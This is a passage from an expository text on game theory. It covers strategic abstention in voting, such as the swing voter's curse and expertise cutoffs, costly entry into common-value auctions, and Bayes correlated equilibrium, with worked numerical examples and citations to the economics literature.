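In the unilateralist's problem, one person's act decides the outcome for everyone. A single ballot rarely does, but a voter who knows little can still serve her own aims best by abstaining, even though voting may be no burden. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) show in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that this again follows from what she can infer from being pivotal. Here, though, the cutoff is in how reliable her information is, whichever candidate it favours.

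### The swing voter's curse

In the 1994 elections in Illinois, about 3.1 million of the 6.1 million registered voters voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. The effort of going to the polls cannot easily explain the difference, because the people who skipped the amendment were already there. They also had not grown tired before reaching it, since Illinois puts constitutional proposals first on the ballot.

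Feddersen and Pesendorfer start their explanation with an example in which voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone wants the alternative if it turns out to be cheap, and otherwise wants to keep the status quo. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters believe the cost is high with probability 0.9.

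Suppose all the uninformed voters back the status quo. One of them can then be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters do that, and only when the cost is low, so the uninformed voter should vote for the alternative too. But if all the uninformed voters did so, each would want to switch back to the status quo. If they all abstain instead, an uninformed vote can matter only when there is exactly one informed voter and the uninformed voter votes against her. Abstaining is then strictly better than voting for either side, even for an uninformed voter who is 90% sure which side is right.

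The general result is that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for one candidate and voting for the other strictly prefers to abstain. Bahar Leventoglu found an error in the original proof, and Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct one in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, a comment on the article.

The full model adds partisans, who support the same candidate in every state. They could outvote the informed voters, so just enough of the uninformed independents vote for the candidate with fewer partisans to cancel the imbalance, and the rest abstain. For example, suppose 36% of a large electorate are partisans of one candidate, 28% are partisans of the other, and one in ten of the independents is informed. The uninformed independents are then 32.4% of the electorate. About a quarter of them offset the eight-point gap, and the others, 24% of the electorate, abstain. The informed independents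 are only 3.6% of the electorate, but they decide the election, by a margin of about 5% of the votes cast.

The prior doesn't appear in this calculation. In a large electorate, uninformed voters help the weaker side even if they think its candidate is probably worse. The winner is almost always the candidate a fully informed electorate would have chosen.

### A cutoff in expertise

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's independents know either everything or nothing, so we can tell in advance which of them might abstain. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2013) lets expertise vary continuously. Each citizen has a private opinion about which of two policies is better, and that opinion is right with probability q, between ½ and 1. Citizens know their own q and the distribution of everyone else's. They all want the better policy, and each policy is equally likely to be the better one. Voting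 is free, and a coin toss breaks ties.

In every equilibrium, a citizen votes for the policy she thinks better if q is at or above a cutoff T, and abstains otherwise. In terms of her belief about the state, this rule has two cutoffs. She votes for policy B if she thinks it better with probability at least T, votes for A if that probability is at most 1 − T, and abstains in between.

To find T, let r be the odds that a vote picked at random is right. A citizen's vote can matter if the others tie or if her policy is one vote behind. Write π₀ for the probability of a tie, π₁ for the probability that the better policy leads by one vote, and π₋₁ for the probability that it trails by one. Voting is worthwhile if

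q(π₀ + π₋₁) ≥ (1 − q)(π₀ + π₁).

A tie does not indicate which policy is better. A one-vote lead does, because the leading policy is r times as likely to be the better one as the trailing one. McMurray assumes that the size of the electorate follows a Poisson distribution, and as its mean grows, π₁/π₀ approaches √r and π₋₁/π₀ approaches 1/√r. The condition then simplifies to q/(1 − q) ≥ √r, so the cutoff satisfies

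T/(1 − T) = √r.

If expertise is uniform between ½ and 1, the cutoff T is 0.71. Those who vote are right 85% of the time on average, so r is 5.8. Its square root is 2.4, which equals the odds that a citizen at the cutoff is right. About 59% of citizens vote, including some whose expertise is below the average of 0.75.

The cutoff does not approach 1 in a very large electorate, even though a citizen who is right 99% of the time has a great many peers who know more. This is because a citizen who is pivotal knows that an unusually large number of those peers have made a mistake. The better policy's expected lead grows with the electorate, but so does the variance of that lead, and a gap of one vote never becomes overwhelming evidence.

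Voters also abstain more when others abstain. If everyone else votes, a voter's best cutoff is 0.63. If everyone else uses that cutoff, the average vote is more reliable, and the best cutoff rises to 0.68. Repeating this step raises the cutoff towards 0.71.

McMurray proves that the best strategy the citizens could share is an equilibrium and always includes some abstention. An ideal system would weight each vote by the voter's expertise. An ordinary election weights all votes equally, but poorly informed citizens can give their votes no weight by abstaining, which compulsory voting would prevent.

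### When other voters learn more

Better information makes the person who receives it more willing to vote and makes everyone else less willing. The effect on turnout therefore depends on who becomes better informed. The table shows McMurray's formula applied to changes in the uniform example.

| Change in expertise | Cutoff | Turnout | Average accuracy of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 59% | 85% |
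| The least expert fifth become 65% accurate | 0.71 | 59% | 85% |
| The least expert fifth become 75% accurate | 0.68 | 84% | 82% |
| A random fifth become infallible | 0.79 | 54% | 93% |
| Everyone is between 65% and 85% accurate | 0.63 | 100% | 75% |

In the second row, the people who learned still abstain, so nothing changes. In the third, they cross the cutoff and vote. They are less accurate than the average voter, so a one-vote lead becomes weaker evidence, and some other citizens who used to abstain also vote. The infallible citizens in the fourth row have the opposite effect. (McMurray gives a cutoff of 0.75 and turnout of 60% for this case, but that calculation counts them as a fifth of voters, when they are more than a third.) In the last row, average expertise is the same as in the first, but citizens are so alike that nobody has reason to defer.

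Low turnout therefore doesn't reliably indicate a bad decision. In this model, the margin of victory is a better guide to the quality of the decision, because it rises with the accuracy of the average vote. This is difficult to apply to real elections, however, because a five-point margin would mean that the average voter is right only 52.5% of the time.

Conflicting interests can also explain close elections, and they give citizens less reason to abstain, since the experts who would then decide may want something else. McMurray extends the model to citizens who do not all want the same policy in a given state. Suppose that in each state 75% of citizens are better off with one policy and 25% with the other, and each citizen's opinion is about which is better for her. If expertise is uniformly distributed, the cutoff falls to about 0.53 and 93% vote.

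### An expert and two amateurs

When voters have a few distinct levels of expertise, there can be several equilibria, and the voters may end up in a bad one. For example, a committee of three has a common aim and faces two equally likely states. It has one expert, who is right with probability 0.9, and two amateurs, who are each right with probability 0.6. Their signals are independent given the state, the majority decides, and a coin toss breaks ties.

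| Who votes | Calculation | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 0.9 | 90% |
| Expert and one amateur | 0.9 × 0.6 + ½(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) | 75% |
| All three | 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² | 79.2% |
| Both amateurs | 0.6² + ½(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) | 60% |

It is an equilibrium for only the expert to vote. If an amateur also voted, he could change the outcome only by disagreeing with her. That would create a tie, and a coin toss would replace a decision that is usually right. His vote would therefore lower the group's chance of choosing correctly from 90% to 75%. If the expert abstained, nobody would vote and a coin toss would decide the outcome.

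It is also an equilibrium for all three to vote. The expert and one amateur disagree 42% of the time. The other amateur then breaks the tie and is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Her vote therefore raises the group's chance of being right by 4.2 percentage points, so she should not abstain. Nor should the expert, whose vote raises it by 19.2 points.

The second equilibrium is almost 11 percentage points worse than the first, but no member can gain by deviating alone, even though everyone wants the same outcome. The group's chance of choosing correctly falls from 79.2% to 75% if one amateur abstains, but rises to 90% if both do. In a third equilibrium, each amateur votes with probability 0.78, and the group's chance is 78.3%, lower than in either of the others.

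No rule for combining the three signals could be right more than 90% of the time. The expert's odds of being right are 9 to 1, while two amateurs who agree have combined odds of only 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so the group should follow the expert even when both disagree with her. If she is right only 65% of the time, the group does better when all three vote, because together they are right 67.2% of the time. But "only the expert votes" is still an equilibrium, so the group can now get stuck with too little voting.

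### When voting has a cost

Even equally skilled voters may have reason to abstain, if evidence for one policy is weaker than evidence for the other. Suppose that three voters each receive a signal favouring A with probability 0.9 when A is better, and a signal favouring B with probability 0.6 when B is better. If all must vote and they follow their signals, the other two split with probability 0.18 when A is better and 0.48 when B is. For a voter whose signal favours A, the odds that A is better, given that she is pivotal, are

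(0.9 × 0.18) ÷ (0.4 × 0.48) = 0.84,

so she should vote for B. Compulsory voting thus gives her a reason to vote against her own signal.

Krishna and Morgan (2012) prove in *Voluntary voting* that this conflict disappears when people can abstain. In all equilibria of their model, some people vote, and everyone who votes follows their signal. In the example, people with a signal for B always vote for B, and people with a signal for A vote for A 79% of the time and otherwise abstain. The group is right 81.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% in the equilibrium under compulsory voting. Krishna and Morgan show that voluntary voting is better whenever voting is free.

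They then give each voter a private cost of voting. In a very large electorate, only a tiny fraction vote, but the right candidate still wins with probability approaching 1. Making everyone else vote would add costs and hardly improve the decision, so voluntary voting is again better.

Results can differ in small groups. In *Costly Voting and Inefficient Participation*, Ghosal and Lockwood (2004) study equilibria in which people vote only if their cost of voting is below a cutoff. When participants vote according to their signals, too few take part, because each bears the whole cost of her vote while everyone benefits from her information. There may also be several equilibria, some better for everyone than others.

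This can happen with only three voters, each right 75% of the time, when the right decision is worth 1 to each and voting costs 0.09. Adding a second voter to the first leaves the chance of a right decision at 75%, because a coin toss settles every disagreement. Adding a third raises it to 84.4%. So one person voting is an equilibrium, and so is all three voting. When all three vote, each gets 0.754 after costs. When only one votes, she gets 0.66 and the others get 0.75, so all three are worse off.

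If the cost is 0.10, the third vote is no longer worth casting, and only one person votes. Compulsory voting would then raise the group's total payoff from 2.15 to 2.23, but the two who would otherwise abstain would each lose slightly.

Ghosal and Lockwood's main results apply to people who decide whether to take part before they learn anything, as when someone agrees to sit on an appointments committee. The results also depend on common values. If participants vote according to private tastes, too many take part, because each vote reduces the chance that anyone else's vote will matter.

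### An unpopular vote in a committee

In those models, voting for either side is equally burdensome. Basak and colleagues consider a committee that sets interest rates, where only a vote for an increase is burdensome, because the public opposes any increase and later finds out how each member voted. A member who thinks an increase is justified would therefore like it to pass without her vote. The members' information may be more or less similar, depending on whether they share a background or area of expertise.

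Suppose a committee of three votes on an increase that is equally likely to be justified or unjustified. If it is justified, each member has a 0.6 probability of receiving a signal that proves it. If it is not, nobody receives the signal. A justified increase is worth 1 to each member, and voting for an increase costs a member 0.4. Given these numbers, a member without the signal never votes for the increase. Suppose also that every member with the signal does. In a diverse committee, the members' signals are independent. In a similar committee, there is a 50% chance that all three members receive the same signal, and otherwise their signals are independent.

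| Votes needed | Chance of being pivotal, diverse committee | Chance of being pivotal, similar committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

If two votes are enough, members with the signal are willing to vote for the increase only in the diverse committee, because in the similar one each expects the other two to pass it without her. If the vote must be unanimous, they are willing only in the similar committee, because members of the diverse one doubt that both colleagues also have the signal.

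Protests show the same contrast between discouragement and encouragement. Basak and colleagues also prove that, if few votes are needed, more diverse information raises the highest equilibrium number of votes for a justified increase.

Independent signals give a committee's members more evidence in total under any voting rule, but the rule determines whether they are willing to act on it.

### Evidence from the laboratory

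Suppose that each member of a seven-person committee has a 25% chance of knowing the state, and those who don't know it know only that it favours candidate A with probability 5/9. If the other uninformed members abstain, an uninformed member who votes for A raises the chance of a right decision by 1.0 percentage point in cases where nobody else is informed, but lowers it by 7.9 points in cases where exactly one other member is informed and votes for B, so in theory she should abstain. If the two states are instead equally likely but two partisans always vote for A, each uninformed member should vote for B with probability about 0.34, which offsets most of the partisans' advantage.

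Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) ran the first experiment on these predictions in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, using committees of fewer than ten voters. They varied the share of partisans and the prior belief about the state. Voters behaved as if they knew about the curse and adjusted for it, though not fully, and some more than others. Turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions closely followed the theory.

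The same researchers then repeated the experiment with committees three times as large, in *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008). Uninformed voters again abstained in significant numbers, and they voted against the partisans more often when the partisan imbalance was larger. The groups made efficient decisions when there was no imbalance, but an imbalance made their decisions worse by considerably more than the theory predicts.

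The clearest departure from equilibrium was that some uninformed voters voted for a candidate whom none of them should support. With no partisans and a prior of 5/9, 20% did so in the small committees and 10% in the large ones, so at most 80% and 90%, respectively, abstained. In the other treatments, this mistake was slightly more common in the larger committees. It is uncertain whether it would be even more common in groups the size of a real electorate.

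These results do not show that the voters reasoned about being pivotal, because someone who simply thinks the uninformed should leave the decision to the informed would also abstain. Morton and Tyran (2011), in *Let the experts decide?*, studied committees in which the two explanations can be told apart. As in the example of the expert and two amateurs, there was one equilibrium in which the poorly informed abstained and another in which everyone voted. When the difference in expertise was large, the equilibrium with abstention was better, and most groups settled on it. When the difference was smaller, the equilibrium in which everyone voted was better, but many poorly informed members still abstained.

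In *Let the Experts Decide?*, an earlier version of the article, Morton and Tyran report that poorly informed voters coordinated on deferring even when this was not an equilibrium. They suggest that letting the experts decide is a social norm that agrees with the theory in some committees but not in others. McMurray also cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which people failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting. If voters follow such a norm, their cutoff may respond to how much they think others know, but not to whether their own votes would improve the decision.

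## Entering an auction for an object of uncertain common value

Companies bidding for a lease to drill under a stretch of seabed all want the same oil, and none knows how much there is. Compiani, Haile and Santanna, in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, call such leases the classic example of a common value. Preparing a serious bid is expensive, so each company must first decide whether to take part. Unlike a voter who agrees with the rest of her committee, a bidder is worse off when others take part, because they may outbid it or raise the price it pays.

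### The winner's curse

Take the two-state normal model again, and let the object be worth 1 to every bidder in the good state and 0 in the bad one. A bidder with a signal of 1 thinks the object is good with probability 0.88. Suppose that bids rise with signals and she wins against four others. She can then infer that all four had lower signals, and the odds that the object is good fall from e² to

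e² · [Φ(0)/Φ(2)]⁴ = 0.51,

which is a probability of only 0.34. Bidders who don't allow for this suffer the winner's curse: they tend to win when they have overestimated the object's value.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If five bidders each bid their own estimate of the object's value, the average price is about 0.61, although the object is worth 0.5 on average. In equilibrium, each bids what the object would be worth on average if her strongest rival had the same signal as she does. If the rival's signal is lower, she wins and pays what the object would be worth on average if the top two signals both equaled the rival's. Her own signal is higher than that, so the object is worth more on average than she pays. If the rival's signal is higher, she loses, and winning would have required paying more than the object is worth on average.

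### The bidder at the cutoff

Now suppose n potential bidders see their signals and then decide whether to pay a cost c to enter. They do not know how many others have entered, and a bidder who is the only entrant gets the object at a price of zero.

Suppose that bidders enter when their signals are at or above a cutoff k, and that bids rise with signals. A bidder exactly at the cutoff has the weakest signal of anyone who enters, so any rival who enters outbids her. She therefore profits only if nobody else enters and the object is good. In the good state, each rival stays out with probability Φ(k−1), so she is indifferent when

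p(k) · Φ(k−1)^(n−1) = c,

where p(k) is her probability that the object is good. Both factors rise with k, so there is one solution.

| Potential bidders | Cutoff at c = 0.3 | Someone enters, good object | Someone enters, worthless object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.42 | 92% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 86% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.66 | 77% | 2% |

With two potential bidders, a bidder at the cutoff is 80% sure that the object is good. But if it is good, there is a 62% chance that her rival also enters and outbids her, in which case she loses the entry cost. In the unilateralist's problem, by contrast, someone who acts unnecessarily loses nothing.

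A good object is less likely to sell when there are more potential bidders. As their number n grows, the chance that anyone enters for a good object falls towards 70%. A bidder earns little by winning against a rival, so a bidder at the cutoff must still have about a 30% chance of being the only entrant to recover her cost. With five potential bidders, every entrant bids at least 0.997, so if two enter, the price is almost the full value of a good object.

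The cutoff satisfies both equilibrium constraints because the object is worthless in the bad state. Whatever she bids, a bidder can't gain from winning a worthless object, and since no price is above 1, she can't lose by winning a good one. Entering is therefore always more attractive the more confident she is that the object is good.

Bidders who are alike can use different cutoffs in equilibrium, even when they know exactly what the object is worth to them. Tan and Yilankaya's *Equilibria in Second Price Auctions with Participation Costs* studies bidders with independent private values, who enter and bid their value if it is above a cutoff. When the bidders are alike, a concave distribution of values guarantees a single cutoff equilibrium, and a strictly convex one guarantees several. For example, suppose two bidders' values lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a value is below v is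 v², and entry costs 0.3. In one equilibrium, both enter when their values are above 0.67. In another, one enters above 0.34 and the other only above 0.94. The first bidder gains from entering even with a fairly low value because her rival seldom enters, and her frequent entry deters the rival.

### When a bad object is still worth having

If the object is worth more than the entry cost even in the bad state, bidders with low signals may enter alongside those with high ones, because a low signal lowers a bidder's estimate of the object's value but also leads her to expect less competition. Murto and Välimäki (2025), in *Affiliated Common Value Auctions with Costly Entry*, study a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. The object has two possible values, both above the entry cost. The pool of potential bidders is large, and their number is Poisson. Their signals take finitely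 many values and are independent given the state. Entrants don't know how many rivals they have.

Suppose that the object is worth 1 or 0.8 with equal probability, that entry costs 0.3, and that each bidder's signal is high with probability 0.75 if the object is worth 1 and 0.25 if it is worth 0.8. If only bidders with high signals entered, they would do so until their expected gain from bidding fell to the entry cost of 0.3. But a bidder with a low signal could then enter, bid zero and expect to gain 0.43 before the entry cost, because the object would probably be worth 0.8, in which case few others would have entered. Both kinds of bidder therefore enter in equilibrium.

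| | Object worth 1 | Object worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected entrants with a high signal | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Expected entrants with a low signal | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Chance that a bidder has no rival | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Value of entering and bidding nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Entry adjusts until a bidder earns the same in both states. Her belief about the state then doesn't matter, so bidders with high and low signals are equally willing to enter. The two groups' bids also overlap, so a bidder with a high signal sometimes loses to one with a low signal.

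Murto and Välimäki show that with more than two signals, it is enough to consider entry by bidders with the highest and lowest signals. The most optimistic bidders expect the most from a bid that earns more in the good state than in the bad one, and the most pessimistic expect the most from a bid that earns more in the bad state. Bidders in between can at best be indifferent about entering. Entry follows a cutoff only if the entry cost is high enough, at least 0.72 in this example. If the object is worth less than the entry cost in the bad state, as in the auction for an object worth 1 or 0, the most efficient pattern of entry always has a cutoff.

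The seller may also have reason to hide the number of entrants. In the example, bidders break even on average, and the seller receives the whole expected surplus of 0.27. If the seller announces how many bidders entered and there are at least two, those with low signals bid what the object would be worth if everyone's signal were low. A bidder with a high signal can beat them by bidding slightly more, and pay less than her own estimate. This extra profit attracts too many bidders with high signals, and since bidders still break even, the resulting loss falls on the seller.

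This is contrary to the linkage principle of Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, under which a seller normally gains by revealing information. Murto and Välimäki prove that hiding the number is better if entry is costly enough but bidders with low signals still enter. They cannot rank the two policies when entry is very cheap. They think their model is particularly relevant to government procurement, where many US federal contracts have only one serious bidder.

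### Correlated signals

Both of these models assume that signals are independent conditional on the state. If signals are instead correlated within each state, a higher signal makes a rival's entry more likely in that state, and a cutoff equilibrium may not exist even when a bad object is worthless.

Take the auction with two potential bidders and an entry cost of 0.3, but let the noise in their signals have a correlation of 0.9. The indifference condition becomes

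p(k) · Φ(r(k−1)) = 0.3, where r = √((1−0.9)/(1+0.9)),

and its only solution is k = 0.37. Now consider a bidder with a signal of 0, who is supposed to stay out.

| Bidder's signal | Object is good | Rival stays out if it is good | Value of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The bidder with the lower signal is less optimistic about the object's value, but much more confident that she would be the only bidder. She would gain 0.07 by entering, so the non-participation constraint fails. The auction then has no symmetric equilibrium in which bidders enter when their signals are above a cutoff and bid more on higher signals. In this example, no such equilibrium exists once the correlation exceeds about 0.44.

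If the signals are identical, two entrants bid the same amount and neither makes a profit. In equilibrium, they can't both be certain to enter at any signal, or both be certain to stay out at any signal above −0.42. There is a symmetric equilibrium in which each enters with probability 1 − 0.3/p(x), which is 0.40 at a signal of 0 and 0.66 at a signal of 1. Higher signals still make entry more likely, but the probability rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

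Landsberger and Tsirelson prove a much more general result in *Correlated signals against monotone equilibria*, a preprint from 2000. It covers symmetric auctions with almost any allocation and payment rules, including auctions of several objects. Signals and bids may have several dimensions, and the cost of bidding may be random and differ between bidders. If there are enough potential bidders and signals behave "in a burst mode", no equilibrium has monotone strategies. Landsberger and Tsirelson consider such behaviour rather typical of interdependent signals.

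Clustered high signals show most clearly why a large number of bidders matters. A bidder at the cutoff can recover her cost only if she has a reasonable chance of facing little competition. With independent signals, a high enough cutoff makes rivals scarce. With clustered signals, there may usually be nobody above a high cutoff, but when one bidder is above it, many others probably are too, so raising the cutoff further does not make rivals scarce for a bidder at the cutoff.

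Because auction theory relies heavily on monotone strategies, Landsberger and Tsirelson conclude that even the existence and uniqueness of a symmetric equilibrium become open questions, though they do not prove that these auctions have no equilibrium. Landsberger (2007) wrote *Non-existence of monotone equilibria in games with correlated signals* to illustrate and explain the result, which he thought readers might find counterintuitive. Researchers had mostly taken the number of bidders as given, so they had rarely studied how a signal affects the decision to take part.

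### What the number of bidders reveals

A bidder who decides for herself whether to enter learns nothing from being in the auction, because she based that decision on a signal she already knew. *Bidder Solicitation, Adverse Selection, and the Failure of Competition* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2017) shows that if the seller instead knows the object's value and chooses how many bidders to invite, an invitation is evidence about the value, and that this can weaken competition even among many bidders.

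An earlier version, Lauermann and Wolinsky's *A Common Value Auction with State Dependent Participation* (2016), gives an example of a first-price auction for an object equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The seller invites two bidders if it is worth 1 and six if it is worth 0, and the bidders do not see how many there are. Each bidder's signal changes the odds that the object is worth 1 by a factor between ⅔ and 3/2. For any bid from ⅓ to ⅖, there is then an equilibrium in which everyone makes that bid, whatever their signals.

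Being invited divides a bidder's odds of being in the good state by three. If all bidders bid the same amount and the seller chooses the winner at random, each bidder wins half the time in the good state and one-sixth of the time in the bad one. Winning therefore multiplies the odds of the good state by three, which exactly cancels the effect of the invitation. Even a bidder with the worst signal then values the object at 0.4 if she wins, so she is willing to pay the common bid.

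A bidder who raises her bid slightly wins every time in both states, so she learns nothing about the state from winning, and her invitation is still bad news about the object's value. Even if she has the best signal, the object is worth only ⅓ to her, so she does not want to outbid the others. Lauermann and Wolinsky describe the tied bidders as "hiding in the crowd", because a tie protects each of them from winning too often when the object is bad.

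With many bidders, the outcome depends on two ratios. Let g be the likelihood of the highest signal in the good state divided by its likelihood in the bad state, and let r be the number of bidders in the good state divided by the number in the bad state. Their product, gr, compares how many bidders have signals near the top in the two states. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2022), in *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation*, prove that:

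- If gr is below 1, the winning bid is almost certain to be the same in both states, so the price reveals nothing about the object.
- If gr is above 1, winning bids are spread out and tend to be higher when the object is good.

The proof depends on what a bidder learns by winning. Suppose bids rise with signals, and a bidder with a signal near the top wins with probability q in the bad state. In a large auction, she wins with probability of about q^(gr) in the good state. With even prior odds, the odds that the object is good, given that she was invited and has won, are therefore

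gr · q^(gr−1).

In the example, g is 3/2 and r is ⅓, so gr is ½. At the highest bid, q is 1 and the object is worth ⅓ to the winner. At a lower bid, with q = ¼, it is worth ½, because a lower bid wins mainly when few bidders have strong signals, and here that is more likely in the good state. Competition among many bidders should push each serious bid up to the object's value to the winner, so the lower bid would have to exceed the highest one. This is a contradiction, so bids cannot rise with signals. If the seller instead invites equally many bidders in both states, gr is 3/2. The object is then worth 0.6 to the winner at the highest bid and 0.43 at the lower one, and bids can rise with signals. With this g, bidders pool if the good state has fewer than two-thirds as many bidders as the bad one.

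An informed seller may well invite more bidders when the object is bad, because fewer of them will have encouraging signals. In the full model, where the seller chooses how many bidders to invite at a small cost for each, Lauermann and Wolinsky report that there is always an equilibrium with a partly informative price. They also report equilibria with pooling when signals take only two values.

With very few bidders, bids can fall as signals improve. Suppose there is one bidder in the good state and 100 in the bad state, and the object still has some value in the bad state. A bidder who is sure the state is good knows she is alone and bids nothing, while one who is sure it is bad has to compete with 99 others and so bids more.

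Bidders with different signals may also pool on the same bid when the number of rivals is random but unrelated to the state. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, a 2022 paper, finds that the winner's curse is then strongest for bids in the middle of the range. The highest bid always wins and the lowest wins only when there are no rivals, so winning with either gives no information about the object. Winning with a middling bid suggests that there were rivals with weaker signals. Bids never fall as signals rise, but they rise strictly, without pooling, only if the expected number of rivals is small.

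### More similar information in congestion games

Basak and colleagues prove that in congestion games with private values, where participants get in one another's way, more similar information makes symmetric equilibria harder to sustain. If h is affine, so that each additional participant has the same effect, signals become more similar in the CAD order if and only if no such game gains a symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium, though some games may lose one. This reverses the result for coordination games. If h isn't affine, the same theorem holds with the stronger sCAD order.

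For example, two firms are deciding whether to enter a small market. Each has a good or a poor technology with equal probability. After paying its entry cost, a firm that enters alone earns 0.3 with a good technology and 0.2 with a poor one. A rival's entry lowers either profit by 0.5. Suppose firms enter only with a good technology.

| Chance that both firms have the same technology | Gain from entering, good technology | Gain from entering, poor technology |
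|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 70% | −0.05 | 0.05 |

This is an equilibrium at 50%, but at 70% both constraints fail, because a firm with a good technology expects its rival to enter and would rather stay out, while a firm with a poor technology expects the market to be empty and would rather enter. No other symmetric pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium either.

For common values, the subtraction in the bank-run proof gives half of a similar result. If β is never positive and signals become more similar in the cCAD order in every state, no new cutoff equilibrium can appear in an affine game. Raising the correlation of normal noise, as in the auction with two bidders, doesn't make signals more similar in this order in every state. In the good state, a signal of 0.37 is below average, so for a bidder with that signal, higher correlation lowers the chance that her rival's signal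 is above 0.37, from 0.74 with independent noise to 0.56 at a correlation of 0.9.

If the number of bidders is fixed, greater similarity between their values helps the seller. Basak and colleagues prove that a CAD increase never lowers the expected revenue of a second-price auction with two bidders who know their own values. Revenue in this auction equals the lower value. Suppose the pairs (low, high) and (high, low) each lose a small probability ε, while (low, low) and (high, high) each gain ε. Only (high, high) yields the high value as revenue, so expected revenue rises by ε times the difference between the high and low values.

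Entry costs can eliminate most of this gain. Suppose each bidder's value is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the chance that a bidder with a value of 1 faces another with a value of 1 rises from 50% to 70%. If entry is free, expected revenue rises from 0.25 to 0.35. If entry costs 0.4, all bidders with a value of 1 enter before the change, but in the symmetric equilibrium after it, each enters with a probability of only 86%, and expected revenue rises from 0.25 to just 0.26.

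## Adding information: which outcomes remain possible

Making players' signals more similar doesn't change how much each player knows about the state. Players can also learn something new from an auditor's report, a rumour or a conversation, and an outside observer seldom knows what they have learned. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (2016), the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris therefore characterize the outcomes that are possible when players have certain signals and may have any others as well. An outcome here is a joint probability distribution of the state and everyone's actions. Bergemann and Morris show that the set of possible outcomes shrinks when players start with more information.

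### A mediator who recommends actions

Imagine a mediator who knows the state and everyone's signals, and who privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator follows a rule that the players know. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if nobody ever gains by disobeying. In a participation game, this gives two obedience constraints for each signal s:

- Told to participate: E( d(A,θ) | s, told to participate ) ≥ 0.
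- Told to stay out: E( d(A,θ) | s, told to stay out ) ≤ 0.

These constraints generalize the participation and non-participation constraints. In an equilibrium with cutoff k, the mediator would recommend that players with signals at or above k participate and that everyone else stay out. A player could predict this recommendation from her own signal, so it would give her no new information, and the constraints would reduce to D(s,k) ≥ 0 and D(s,k) ≤ 0. In general, the recommendation can also depend on the state and on other players' signals, and a player learns something from it.

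The mediator need not exist, because we can relabel any extra signal a player receives as a recommendation to take the action it leads to. If several signals lead to the same action, that action is still best on average when we merge them. Every equilibrium with extra signals therefore corresponds to an obedient rule, and every obedient rule is an equilibrium when the recommendations are the extra signals. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) uses this equivalence for auctions in which the analyst does not know what the bidders know. As Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design*, the constraints are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations, so linear programming can find the most extreme outcomes.

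### How often can a player be led into a mistake?

Suppose one player faces two equally likely states. Participating gives her a payoff of +1 in the good state and −2 in the bad one. Without any information she stays out, because she would lose ½ on average by participating.

Let g and b be the probabilities that the mediator recommends participating in the good and bad states. She obeys that recommendation if

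½ · g · 1 − ½ · b · 2 ≥ 0, or b ≤ g/2.

Since g is at most 1, she participates in the bad state at most half the time. The mediator can reach this limit. In the good state it always recommends participating, and in the bad state it does so half the time. A player who receives this recommendation believes the state is good with probability 1/(1 + ½) = ⅔. Her expected gain is ⅔ − 2 × ⅓ = 0, so she is just willing to participate. She also follows a recommendation to stay out, because the mediator makes it only in the bad state.

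Now suppose she already has a signal of her own that is correct 80% of the time.

After a good signal, her expected gain from participating is 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she is willing to participate every time she gets one, even if the recommendation contains no information. In the bad state, she gets a good signal with probability 0.2, so these mistakes add 0.2 to the probability that she participates in that state.

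After a bad signal, the good state has a probability of only 0.2. If g and b now stand for the recommendation probabilities after this signal, obedience requires

0.2 · g · 1 − 0.8 · b · 2 ≥ 0, or b ≤ g/8.

In the bad state, she can therefore be led to participate after a bad signal at most one time in eight. She receives a bad signal in that state with probability 0.8, so these mistakes contribute at most 0.8 × ⅛ = 0.1, which brings the total to at most 0.3.

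Her own signal also limits how often the mediator can keep her out when she should participate.

| Accuracy of her own signal | Most participation in the bad state | Least participation in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 90% | 15% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A signal that is 60% accurate does not restrict the mediator, because the player would stay out whether the signal was good or bad. A signal restricts the mediator only if it is more than two-thirds accurate, because a good signal alone is then enough to make her participate.

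These limits assume that the mediator can see her signal. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) studies the same problem with a regulator who wants a depositor to stay with a bank. It finds that fewer outcomes are possible if the regulator has to ask the depositor for her signal. In the example with 80% accuracy, having to ask lowers the maximum participation in the bad state from 30% to about 25%.

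The mediator's information is also free. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) studies players who have to pay for what they learn. Outcomes must then satisfy a second condition, separation, which means that two recommendations that lead to different beliefs cannot share a best action. The 50% outcome violates separation because a player without a signal of her own could stay out after either recommendation and do just as well, so she would not pay for the information. At 49%, she gains a little by following the recommendation, so she might pay a small price for it. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, outcomes that satisfy both conditions come arbitrarily close to every Bayes correlated equilibrium. The cost of information can make players much worse off even when it hardly restricts their behaviour.

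### Public or private recommendations

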